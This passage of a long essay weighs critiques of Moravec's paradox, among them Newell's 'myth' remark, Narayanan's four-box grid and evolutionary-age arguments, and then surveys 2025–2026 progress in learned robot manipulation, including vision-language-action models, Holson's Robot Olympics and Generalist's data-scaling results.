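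### What Newell called a myth

In a chapter on the history of AI, Allen Newell (1983), one of the field's founders, called the contrast between easy reasoning and hard perception a "myth". He was describing a division among researchers between 1955 and 1965. People now cite the remark as a criticism of Moravec's paradox, but Newell wrote it five years before *Mind Children*.

In those years, people trying to build intelligent machines split into two camps. One described intelligence with continuous quantities, as an engineer describes an electrical circuit, and worked on recognizing letters, speech and images. The other wrote programs that manipulate symbols and used them to play games and prove theorems. This second camp became the field of AI, and its members thought recognition was intellectually shallow. According to Newell, that attitude gave rise to the myth that higher reasoning was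 fairly easy to automate and the abilities people share with animals were very hard, so recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving an add-on. He thought each camp had simply chosen the tasks that suited its tools. By 1971 the organizers of the main AI conference had decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition.

Newell explains how people came to believe in the contrast, but this does not show that it is false, and he offers no measurements against it. His chapter does contain evidence that computers were bad at reasoning too. In the early 1970s, theorem-proving programs could handle only trivial theorems, and real mathematics seemed "as far away as ever".

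The same chapter contains the best reply to him. In 1965 AI researchers took up vision themselves, and by the end of the decade laboratories at MIT, Stanford and SRI were connecting cameras to mechanical arms. People with the same training and the same computers were then working on both kinds of task. If the contrast had come only from the split between the camps, it should have faded, but the robots in those laboratories still had trouble picking up a block.

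### Narayanan's four boxes

In his January 2026 critique, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan sorts example tasks into four boxes by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

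Narayanan argues that AI researchers pay attention to only two of the four boxes. Soccer interests them because people's ability to play it shows that it is possible, and web search because it makes people more productive. Nobody discusses tic-tac-toe because it is too easy, and serious researchers avoid predicting hit songs because there is so little progress. Suppose that each box contains 100 tasks. Then half of the tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, and so are half of the tasks that are easy for people, so a task's difficulty for people does not predict its difficulty for AI. But anyone who ignores the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both will find that every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other. The paradox would then describe what AI researchers choose to work on.

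Even the interesting boxes are open to dispute. In the comments on the essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, one reader objected that soccer is hard for most people, while searching the web is easy but tedious. Another thought Narayanan was attacking a claim nobody had made, because the paradox was only ever an ironic remark about chess and dishwashers.

Narayanan says that no one has tested the paradox, and the attempts so far mostly support him. *Artificial Intelligence and the Dual Paradoxes* (2025) has a section labeled a test, but it only lists tasks chosen because they are hard to automate, such as surgery, plumbing and competitive sport. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) goes further and scores work in the American labor market on four measures: how much people differ at a task, how much data exists, how much of the knowledge people cannot put into words,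 and how far ahead the brain's algorithms are. But it uses differences between people as a stand-in for evolutionary history, and those differences can have other causes.

The closest thing to Narayanan's graph covers only a narrow field. *CogToM* (2026) tests whether language models can work out what other people believe, want or perceive. For each type of task, it plots how often two human experts agreed on the answers against how accurate the models were. Most of the points lie near the diagonal, so the models usually did worse on tasks where the experts disagreed more. But on one cluster of tasks, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while the models averaged only 30% to 80% accuracy, with the lowest scores in the Percept category. When the dull tasks are included, then, tasks that are harder for people are mostly harder for AI too, with a group of exceptions that looks like Moravec's,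 though agreement between two experts is only a rough measure of how easy a question is.

### Why the whole grid may not matter

Narayanan's grid is a good argument against using how hard tasks are for people to forecast AI in general. But Premise 2 only compares sensorimotor skills with formal reasoning, so it can be true even if nobody can predict stock prices. A defender can fairly set aside the examples of hit songs and ancient scripts, because neither has much to do with the age of a skill.

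The neglected boxes still matter within each group. Judging brightness, one of Narayanan's dull examples, is an extremely old sensory skill. *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour* explains that sensitivity to light had to exist before receptor cells could, and receptor cells before eyes. Judging brightness also mattered for survival, so it meets both of Erdil's conditions, that a skill be old and valuable. Yet a light sensor that costs less than a dollar can turn on a street lamp at dusk. Defenders can reply that such a simple function left little room for improvement, so further selection added nothing. That is plausible, but it adds a third condition to premise 2, that better designs were still available, and we can't tell from a skill's age whether it meets that condition.

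Another reader of Narayanan's newsletter proposed an explanation that does not depend on evolution. On this view, robotics is hard because the physical world is complicated, and people fail to notice because they are so well adapted to it. Four bits are enough to record what is on each of a chessboard's 64 squares, so the whole position fits in 32 bytes. The reader wrote that the physical state of a flower would not fit into exabytes, which are billions of gigabytes. The comparison exaggerates, because a robot can put a flower in a vase without knowing the position of every molecule in it. But physical complexity would still produce much the same pattern of easy and hard skills as evolutionary age, and it would be an obstacle for any designer.

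### Whether reasoning is a separate skill

Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning, the newer skill, is easy to engineer. Moravec thought that abstract reasoning rests on much older sensorimotor knowledge, and Narayanan suspects that it may be impossible to learn reasoning without this foundation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec in the 1970s worked only in closed domains, such as a set of blocks with fixed rules, and failed elsewhere because they lacked common sense. In January 2026, Narayanan described as "very much unsolved" the kind of AI reasoning that could replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research.

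Part of Narayanan's judgment was out of date within the year, because AI had by then solved dozens of open problems in the kind of real mathematics that had seemed far away to Newell. Another part was right, since AI still cannot run a whole research project to a professional standard.

The same results suggest that reasoning is fairly separable from sensorimotor skill. Language models that correctly answer every math question in a test can still do no better than chance at recognizing a rotated shape. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues more generally that a system can be intelligent without any intuition for the physical world, and that it could in theory acquire such intuition without a body, though having one would make this much easier. Narayanan could answer that language models learned from text written by people with bodies, and may have picked up some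 of the foundation that way. But premise 2 holds if an AI can reason well while moving badly, however it learned to reason.

Narayanan's guess about what limits AI reasoning weakens premise 2 more than his doubts about the grid do. He suggests that AI improves quickly where something can check its attempts. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result immediately, but no one can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. The idea extends to physical skills, since a simulator can detect whether a robot has fallen.

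| Task | Age of the skill | Can a computer check attempts? | When machines matched the best people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Recent | Yes | 1997 |
| Naming objects in photographs | Old | Yes, against labels | About 2015 |
| Running on a prepared track | Old | Yes, in simulation | 2026 |
| Proving theorems | Recent | Yes, with a proof checker | 2026 |
| Running a research project | Recent | Mostly not | Not yet |

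In these five cases, machines can do the tasks whose results can be checked and cannot do the others, regardless of how old the skill is. Machines surpassed sprinters and produced major new mathematics in the same year. Checking does not explain why machines beat people at chess almost thirty years before they did at running, an order that premise 2 would lead one to expect. Five hand-picked tasks also prove very little, which was Narayanan's complaint about the paradox.

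### Communication

Communication is an old skill, yet computers far outdo people at it. Erdil answers that it came under little selection before human culture took off. That may be correct, but whenever an old skill turns out to be easy to engineer, a defender of the paradox can say that selection on it must have been weak.

The history of selection for a skill is hard to establish independently. In the essay that McCarthy criticized, Moravec described octopuses and squid that control about a million separate spots of color on their skin, and deep-sea squid that produce patterns of colored light. He concluded that these displays must serve social purposes and might carry a lot of information. McCarthy replied that this needed evidence. If Moravec was right, some animals were under strong selection for communication long before there were people.

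Whether communication was easy to engineer also depends on how one defines the task. Sending bits along a wire was easy, but holding a conversation was not, and computers learned to do it well only in the 2020s. Communication therefore counts as an early success for machines if one measures speed, but a late one if one measures understanding. Premise 2 gives no rule for choosing between these measures.

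### Flight

AI researchers have long used flight as a reason not to imitate biology. Newell reports that early AI engineers often said that nobody builds a flying machine by simulating a bird. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo applied the comparison to forecasting. He had an assistant collect data on the power and weight of historical engines, and found that powered flight arrived at about the time when engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the airplane, but that the decade of its invention depended on engines.

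Kokotajlo argues that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work. A brain ten times as large would use ten times as much energy and would not fit through the birth canal, so selection favored intricate, efficient circuits in a small brain. A childhood ten times as long would provide more experience, but also more chances to be killed by predators, so selection built in instincts. An engineer with a large computer and plenty of data faces neither limit. The brain would be just as intricate even if a larger, simpler network could do everything it does, so its intricacy is almost no evidence that such a network would fail.

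In Kokotajlo's view, someone who argues from a feature of the brain also has to show that a machine needs the feature and that engineers will not find a way to provide it soon after they have enough computing power. Birds are far more energy-efficient than airplanes, for example, but airplanes did not need that efficiency. Birds also control their flight very well. Airplanes did need control, but it was not very hard to provide.

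*Brains, Planes, Blimps and Algorithms* disputes the claim that the airplane's inventors took little from biology. The Wright brothers spent a long time studying birds, developed simple models of lift and tested them in a wind tunnel. Kokotajlo knew that they had studied birds, but thinks someone would soon have flown anyway, since a powerful enough engine makes up for a crude design. He considers flight weak evidence because it is only one case, and would like to see a study of other machines with counterparts in nature.

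Flight also supports a strict reading of premise 2. More than a century after the Wright brothers, no aircraft combines a bird's efficiency with its ability to land on a branch and repair itself, and Kokotajlo notes that engineers still lack a complete theory of flapping wings. Yet they have built planes that carry passengers across oceans without matching a bird in every respect. If robotics follows the same course, household robots could be very useful while their hands are still much worse than human hands at some things. The comparison fails if chores require most of what a human hand can do. A plane can avoid trees, but a kitchen robot has to handle cups and drawers designed for human hands.

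### Eyes that evolved many times

If a good design is extremely rare, blind selection should not produce it repeatedly. Eyes are the standard example of repeated evolution. According to *The new biology*, an often-cited 1977 publication concluded that light receptors had evolved independently 40 to 65 times. Human and octopus eyes both form images, but the octopus's optic nerve connects to the back of the retina, so the octopus has no blind spot.

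Biologists later found that these inventions were less independent than they had seemed. In the 1990s they discovered that mutations in corresponding genes cause similar eye defects in flies, mice and people. The gene is called Pax-6 in vertebrates, and many other groups of animals also use a version of it to build eyes. Animals with eyes also share opsins, the proteins that react to light. Other parts, such as lens proteins, often came into use much later and separately. Evolution therefore built eyes many times from partly shared components, so the number of times eyes evolved does not show how hard it was for those shared components to evolve.

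Shulman and Bostrom conclude from such cases that a trait found in several lineages that evolved it separately cannot have been extraordinarily difficult to evolve once their last common ancestor existed. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. It already had a primitive nervous system, so the difficulty could lie in evolving nerve cells, but engineers have working substitutes for those.

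The same reasoning extends to handling objects, which matters more for robotics now than eyes do. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools with their trunks and octopuses with their arms. A beak, a trunk and a boneless arm have almost nothing in common mechanically, so there seem to be many ways to build a body that manipulates objects and a brain that controls it, rather than one rare solution. But none of these animals can thread a needle, and the full dexterity of the human hand evolved only once. Each lineage also had hundreds of millions of years, so repeated evolution shows that a solution can be found, but not that it can be found quickly.

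### What the genome bottleneck does to premise 2

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so people must learn much of their sensorimotor skill within one lifetime. This makes it difficult to say how old a skill is. Primate hands are tens of millions of years old, buttons are a few centuries old, and a child takes several years to learn to button a shirt. A few years later, the child uses some of the same learning machinery to learn long division. If evolution mainly refined a way of learning, both skills depend on it, and its age cannot explain why one is harder to engineer than the other.

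Defenders can reply that the genome limits a brain's design less than it seems to. In the comments on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, one reader suggested that DNA is like the seed from which a computer game generates an entire world, so a brain could contain more design than its genome. Another reader answered that a seed cannot create useful design out of nothing. If a particular arrangement takes 100 bits to specify, finding a seed that produces it would take about 2^100 tries on average. The process that unfolds the seed can also contain design, but in animals that process is chemistry and a mother's body, which did not evolve mainly to encode motor skill. This answer is persuasive, and it implies that evolution can contribute only as much to movement as a genome and its surroundings can carry.

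A better defense is that this small contribution includes built-in starting points for old skills but not for new ones. For example, a foal stands within hours of birth, while no animal is born knowing algebra. Premise 2 then becomes a claim about inherited knowledge of bodies and objects. Engineers would have to replace that knowledge with data or a simulator, as they have already done for walking.

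Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where Zador works, reports his suggestion that the bottleneck may help animals learn quickly and behave intelligently, because a genome with so little room cannot store a separate solution for everything. If he is right, evolution had to find general rules, and an engineer who discovered similar rules would make progress on many old skills at once. The total work would then depend little on the number of old skills and mostly on how hard the general rules are to find, which cannot be estimated from a skill's age.

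### Which meanings of "hard" survive

People's inability to explain how they see and walk was a serious obstacle when programmers wrote rules by hand. It is much less of an obstacle for engineers who can train a network. It still matters when they have to define a score for the robot's performance, because they can't reward a good grip without some way of recognizing one. The difficulty of checking performance affects new skills such as legal argument as much as old ones.

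The evidence is against the idea that good solutions are rare for early vision and walking. Eyes evolved repeatedly, trained networks develop edge detectors like those in a cat's brain, and training produces walking policies from random starting points in minutes. Good solutions may still be rare for dexterity, and for learning from as little experience as a child has. But the argument for that has to rest on the particular skill, because age did not predict how rare solutions were for vision and walking.

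"Hard" can also mean that people are already close to the best possible performance. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that people are excellent at tasks that mattered in their evolution and poor at many others, including chess, where a machine needs little computation to beat any human. The low human standard explains well why machines passed people at chess so early. The argument also implies that the human standard is high for old skills, but a high standard is not necessarily a limit. A robot has now run 100 meters faster than any man, though it crashed into a barrier behind the finish line. Selection favored human bodies that could stop, heal and live on a little food for decades, as well as run fast.

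Premise 2 is therefore easiest to defend as a claim about matching everything an animal does at once. Engineers have built machines that beat birds and runners on single measures but remain far behind on the combination. How much this slows robotics depends on how many of those abilities a job requires. An inspection robot on a factory floor can recharge every few hours and call for help when it falls, but a robot that looks after a frail person at home has to be gentle, steady and reliable at the same time.

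### A test that could settle it

A proper test would fix the sample of tasks before anyone looked at the results. Researchers could draw several hundred tasks at random from lists of what people do at work and at home, keeping the trivial and hopeless ones (Narayanan's dull boxes). They would then measure four things separately.

1. Biologists who did not know the AI results would estimate each skill's age from the most distant relatives that share it. Lampreys and people share the basic rhythm of forward movement, so that skill is at least 560 million years old. A precise grip with the fingertips would be much younger. The biologists would need a rule, written in advance, for mixed cases such as buttoning a shirt.
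2. Other researchers would measure the supply of data, by counting the available recordings and noting whether a computer can check attempts.
3. They would estimate how much money and labor had gone into automating the task, since Narayanan thinks the paradox mainly reflects what people choose to work on.
4. They would record when a machine first met a fixed standard, for example matching an average adult in 95 of 100 attempts in a place it had never seen. Tasks that no machine can do yet would stay in the sample, marked as later than the present.

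A simple model for the results would be

log(years to automation) = a + b × log(age) + c × log(data) + d × log(effort)

with the years counted from a common starting date, such as 1950. Premise 2 predicts that b is clearly above zero, so that older skills take longer even when data and effort are equal. If scarce data is the real cause, as Physical Intelligence suspects, c should be negative and b close to zero.

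Old skills usually have little data because people perform them without writing anything down. For most tasks, we therefore can't separate the effect of a skill's age from the effect of scarce data. We can learn more from exceptions, such as old skills with plenty of data.

| | Plenty of data or automatic checking | Little of either |
|---|---|---|
| **Old skill** | Recognizing faces, walking | Feeling whether a knot is about to slip |
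| **Recent skill** | Chess, programming | Choosing a research question, negotiating a treaty |

If a skill's age predicts how hard it is to engineer, machines should have mastered walking late, even though they can practise it in simulators, and should soon choose research questions well, even though they lack data to learn this from. If the availability of data is what predicts difficulty, machines should have mastered walking early and should take longer to choose research questions well.

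Even several hundred tasks might provide only a few independent observations. Deep learning made progress possible on nearly all recognition tasks within a few years, so a hundred of them might count as one observation, and the sample would have to include many unrelated families of skill. Everyone who designs such a study also knows roughly which tasks proved hard, which could influence how they define a task or its age. The researchers could guard against this by publishing two predictions of the order in which machines will learn the tasks they cannot yet do, one based on age and one on data, and checking in five years which was more accurate.

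## How far learned manipulation has come

Nobody has run a test that separates the effect of a skill's evolutionary age from the effect of scarce data, but manipulation comes close to a natural experiment. Handling objects is an old skill for which hardly any recordings existed until recently, and companies are now making them in large numbers. If scarce data was the main obstacle, robots should be improving quickly, whereas more recordings should help much less if the obstacle was the skill's age.

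Robot hands have improved quickly but are still far behind robot legs. Popa (2026) reported in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that people who build robots call even record-breaking sprints the easy part of the problem.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers mostly used ready-made language and vision networks to identify objects or to turn a spoken request into a goal, while a hand-engineered program still moved the arm. Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models in Robotics*, date the first vision-language-action models to 2022 and 2023. In these models, neural networks handle every step from camera image to movement.

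Engineers start with a network already trained on text and images from the web. Physical Intelligence built its model π0.7 on Gemma 3, a Google network with four billion parameters, and added an "action expert", a network of 860 million parameters that generates the movements (sizes from The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*). In an interview for Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explained that this start helps because, before anyone trains the model to make tea, it has already learned roughly what a teapot is and that a person might want to fill it with water.

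The next step is imitation learning from hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations of a task. During training, the model receives an image and an instruction and predicts what the person did next. In the simplest version, training reduces

error = (recorded movement − predicted movement)²

summed over all the motors. This version has a flaw. If half of the demonstrations pass to the left of a glass and half to the right, the prediction with the smallest error is the average, which knocks the glass over. Many action experts therefore start from random numbers and refine them in several steps into one complete movement, so the robot goes left on some attempts and right on others.

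The model outputs a short burst of movement, often about a second long, rather than a single motor command. This is partly because motors may need new commands 100 times a second, and a network with billions of parameters would struggle to process the scene and choose a movement that often. Bursts also require fewer decisions, which leaves fewer chances for a small error to carry the robot into a position that no demonstration covers. The drawback is that the robot reacts late if something slips in the middle of a burst. Physical Intelligence reduced this problem in 2025 with a system that computes the next burst while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

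Engineers usually pretrain a model on many tasks and robots, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of demonstrations for one task. The model still inherits the limits of the people who operated the robot. They work slowly because they can't feel what the gripper touches, and careful operators make few mistakes, so their recordings rarely show how to recover from one.

Reinforcement learning on the physical robot addresses both weaknesses. The robot attempts the task by itself, and people record whether it succeeded and sometimes take over to correct it. A second network learns to estimate from the images how well an attempt is going. If the estimate rises after a movement, training makes that movement more likely. Physical Intelligence used a method of this kind, called Recap, to train separate specialist models for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It then trained a single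 general model, π0.7, on recordings of the specialist models' attempts, with labels for speed and quality. In *π0.7* (2026), the general model matched the specialist models' success rates and sometimes worked faster.

A strong general model cannot replace this training. In tests by Anthropic, general AI models that controlled a robot arm directly did far worse at manipulation than those that could call on a vision-language-action (VLA) model. When a general model supervised the VLA model and could overrule it, the pair still did worse than the VLA model alone, though the best supervisors came close. The strongest supervisors did help on tasks that the VLA model could not do by itself. So far, good reasoning has helped mainly with movements the robot has not practiced.

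### Why hands are harder than legs

In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes pushing a pencil across a table with one finger. The pencil moves forward a little and then turns away from the finger. How it turns depends on microscopic details of the surfaces underneath it that no camera can see. Goldberg thinks better sensors and better physics will never make this motion exactly predictable.

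People can't predict a pencil's path either, but they can pick one up. They curl their fingers around it so that it can't escape in any direction, then close them, a technique roboticists call caging. This matters for the evolutionary argument because any designer would face the same obstacle. A researcher-level AI could not calculate the pencil's path, however much physics it knew. It would have to find movements that work without the calculation, as evolution did.

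Walking also involves contact, but it tolerates larger errors. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. According to Goldberg, once the robot is holding the glass, an error of less than a millimeter can determine whether the glass falls.

Soft materials are even harder for robots to handle. Three numbers give the position of a rigid object such as a mug, and three more give its orientation. A crumpled towel takes far more numbers to describe, because each part of it can fold separately. Goldberg also mentions cables, bags and the inside of a human body, where a surgeon's cut can fill the view with blood.

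A hand has many more joints to control than a gripper that only opens and closes. Goldberg counts about 20 independent movements in a hand with fingers. If each could take only ten positions, the hand would have 10^20 postures, and a sequence of 20 postures would allow 10^400 movements. Goldberg contrasts this with language, a single string of words. With a vocabulary of about 20,000, a 20-word sentence has about 10^86 possible combinations. That is also far too many to search, but language models learned to write from examples of the tiny fraction that people use, so the number of possible movements is a problem mainly when examples are missing.

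### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Goldberg estimates how many examples are missing. By his estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to take in all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. For example, someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 87,000 years to read 11 trillion words, roughly the size of a large training set in 2024.

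Robots need recordings that combine video with motor commands, and the web has almost none. Goldberg put the largest reported set of teleoperated demonstrations at about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that pace,

100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data collected per year = 100,000 years

before robots have as much data as ChatGPT. Goldberg doesn't expect to wait that long. The calculation is his argument against relying on teleoperation alone.

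Ken Goldberg considers simulation and online video weak substitutes for data from real robots. Simulation worked well for walking, but it is unreliable for the contact and friction involved in handling objects. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it of people cooking or folding, but it is very hard to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture. Goldberg proposes putting robots to work early on narrow jobs and recording everything they do. To make them reliable enough for customers, engineers would combine learned models with older methods based on geometry and physics, which they can test and repair piece by piece. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, did this with machines that sort packages, and collected 22 years of data in four years. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour. Because the data cover only sorting, they are less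 useful for training a household robot than 22 years of data on varied tasks would be.

Goldberg's estimate of the wait was soon out of date. In November 2025 the company Generalist announced that it had 270,000 hours (31 years) of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and said it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week (Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*). At 10,000 hours a week, it would collect about 59 years of data each year, which would cut the wait from 100,000 years to about 1,700. By April 2026 it had half a million hours, or 57 years. The collection would have to double about 11 more times to match Goldberg's figure, which would take about 11 years if it doubled every year.

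Nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. A vision-language-action model gets much of its knowledge of objects from the web, and children learn to handle objects with far less than 100,000 years of practice. The data gap therefore measures how little robots have had to learn from compared with language models, but it is a poor way to predict when robots will be ready.

### The Robot Olympics

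Holson, who works at the company Robust AI, wanted to find out what robots could not yet learn from demonstrations. The robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games had disappointed him because people want robots that do chores. Robots that fold towels impressed him, but he thought that task happened to suit existing methods. His *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025) lists four general weaknesses. Operators could not feel the force at the robot's wrist, had no sense of touch, and could do little with the robot's fingers beyond opening and closing them. The robots also seemed accurate only to within 1 to 3 centimeters. Folding a towel requires none of the missing abilities, so Holson chose 15 tasks that he thought would require them and filmed himself doing each one.

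To win a medal, a team had to send an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing the task by itself, taking at most ten times as long as Holson did. The table shows who had done each task when Holson reviewed the results.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: nobody | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
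| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Straighten, hang and button a dress shirt: nobody |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange: nobody without a tool |
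| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Wash peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year to a year and a half, except for the dress shirt, which he expected to take three to ten years. Physical Intelligence announced its entries on December 22, 2025, about three months after he set the challenge. Scientific American credits the company with completing 11 of the 15 tasks. That count probably includes peeling the orange, which the robot did with a metal tool because its gripper could not do it alone. Physical Intelligence doesn't count the orange as a success, which leaves ten.

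Physical Intelligence departed from Holson's setup in other ways too. Some of its robots stood in one place, which probably made little difference for tasks at a table. Its change to the key task mattered more. In Holson's version, someone drops a keyring into the robot's hand, and the robot must turn the right key into position without putting the keys down. Physical Intelligence let its robot pick the key up from a table, and Holson still lists the one-handed version as unclaimed.

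The company fine-tuned one model, π0.6, for each task instead of designing separate programs. This usually took less than nine hours of demonstrations, and about eight for the sock. It worked because π0.6 had been pretrained on earlier robot data. An ordinary vision-language network that the company fine-tuned instead never completed a task and got 9% of the way through on average, compared with 72% for π0.6. This is some of the best evidence that experience with one set of objects helps a robot learn to handle others.

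The average success rate of 52% is poor for a household robot but enough to win a medal, because a medal requires only one good video. A robot that succeeds half the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The medals show that robots can do these tasks, but with a 52% success rate they were still far from doing them dependably.

Holson was most surprised that Physical Intelligence's robots had no force sensors, which he had thought they would need to spread peanut butter and turn a key. Instead, they had cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers. When the knife presses on the bread, the model can infer the force from camera images of the blade bending and the bread giving way. Holson concluded that he had "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras and simple grippers. He had meant his tasks to require new inventions, but more demonstrations were enough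 for most of them.

He cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He went no lower because a different table, different lighting or a different sock might still make the robot fail. In his experience, each step toward generality takes about ten times as much data. If each of those three changes counts as a step, a single chore that took nine hours of demonstrations would need 9,000 hours, which is more than a year of continuous recording.

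Holson then set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, the second part of the challenge. Catching a thrown egg, driving in a nail and throwing a yo-yo require speed, which the first set did not. Others require finer finger control, such as turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, or sorting a poker hand without showing the cards. The hardest is probably putting a duvet cover on a comforter, which the robot has 46 minutes to do. He also asked for robots to clean up a large ketchup spill without leaving residue, because readers had complained that some robots waved the sponge around without cleaning much. No winners from this set had been widely reported by early December 2026, although robots had already done a simpler form of bed-making.

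Holson describes today's robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer", which would put them ahead of the one-year-old in Moravec's 1988 remark.

### More data and higher reliability

Generalist's results bear most directly on whether data is the bottleneck. With its GEN-0 model, the company measured how the error in predicting a robot's next movement fell as it added pretraining data. The results fit a power law,

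L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the error, D is the amount of data, and D_c and α are constants that depend on the task. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same percentage. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times the data would lower the error by about 21%, and a hundred times by about 37%. Language models follow similar laws, which let companies predict that larger training runs would pay off.

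Models with one billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while models with six and seven billion kept improving. Generalist notes that researchers had seen the same stagnation in language models only in networks about a hundred times smaller. It connects this difference to Moravec's paradox, suggesting that physical skill may need more computation than abstract reasoning before it improves at all. That is possible, but the comparison is loose because robot and language models also differ in their data and design.

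A lower prediction error also does not guarantee that a robot finishes the job. Generalist ran blind comparisons of its models on robots and found that more pretraining raised success rates. But the best rates, up to 99%, came only when the company used all of its task-specific data, more than 550 hours, rather than 1% of it. Generalist's next model had almost twice as much data and did much better, which suggests that robotics was still limited by data, although the company had announced with the earlier results that it no longer was.

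Generalist's *GEN-1* (April 2026) describes a model pretrained on data from people, with no robot data. The people wore inexpensive recording devices on their hands while they worked, so they moved at normal speed and could feel what they touched. The model then needed only about an hour of robot data for each new task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
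| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. In other runs it packed blocks more than 1,800 times and folded 86 T-shirts without anyone stepping in. It recovered from accidents that its training did not cover. When someone knocked a washer out of its grip, it sometimes put the washer down and picked it up again, and sometimes used its other hand.

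These numbers are impressive for a learned policy, but the averages in the table cover only three tasks, in settings that Generalist chose. The company acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. GEN-1 had both more data and better training methods than GEN-0, so the jump from 64% to 99% does not show what data alone contributed. The comparison with no pretraining is less confounded, and it shows a large gain.

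### Where robots work without help

Rivière and Denain chose 14 tasks and judged how close robots were, as of February 2026, to doing each one autonomously in the real world, a more practical question than Holson or Generalist asked.

| Stage | Handling objects | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking items in a warehouse | Working underwater |
| Pilot projects | None | Delivering food, carrying a person through a building |
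| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | None |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash | None |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals | None |

Robots had performed all three navigation tasks outside the laboratory, but only one of the 11 manipulation tasks. Warehouse picking works because the owner can arrange the building around the robot and each pick is simple. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. Mistakes there also do little harm. Goldberg says that a logistics company can tolerate dropping 1% of its packages, while a surgeon cannot work to that standard.

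A robot at Berkeley helped to build an IKEA shelf, but it handled only one type of plank, and a person drove in all the screws. Robots had demonstrated parts of kitchen cleaning, such as loading large dishes or wiping a counter, but no one had combined them into the whole job. Most robots took three to ten times as long as a person, but this was a smaller problem because speed hardly matters if the owner is out.

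Rivière and Denain consider transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks, the main bottleneck. They note that a robot in the Robot Olympics turned a key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. A robot that opens one lock half the time has no obvious use. The clearest exceptions were laundry and tidying. A Physical Intelligence model trained on data from about 104 homes could tidy bedrooms in new homes nearly as well as a model trained in those homes, though often not on the first try.

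Whether robots can fold laundry also depends on how the task is defined. By early 2026 robots from Dyna Robotics had folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and the customers accepted 99% of them. But towels vary much less than clothes, and Rivière and Denain left laundry in the laboratory category because no company had deployed a robot for the full range of ordinary clothes.

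Two weeks after their survey, Physical Intelligence (2026) published reports from two partners that ran π0.6 at customers' sites. Weave's robots folded mixed clothing at a laundromat in San Francisco, and Ultra's robots packed orders in a warehouse for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Adding Weave's own recordings to the pretraining data halved how often its staff had to step in. This puts Goldberg's proposal into practice, since paid work produces the data for better robots. It also moves laundry folding some way out of the laboratory, though both companies keep people on call to take over remotely.

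Robots are much further from doing general household work. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early. It found that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). Generalist's 99% success rate is so much better largely because it was measured on different tasks. A robot can fold one kind of box almost perfectly after an hour of practice and still fail at most household tasks.

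### First signs of transfer

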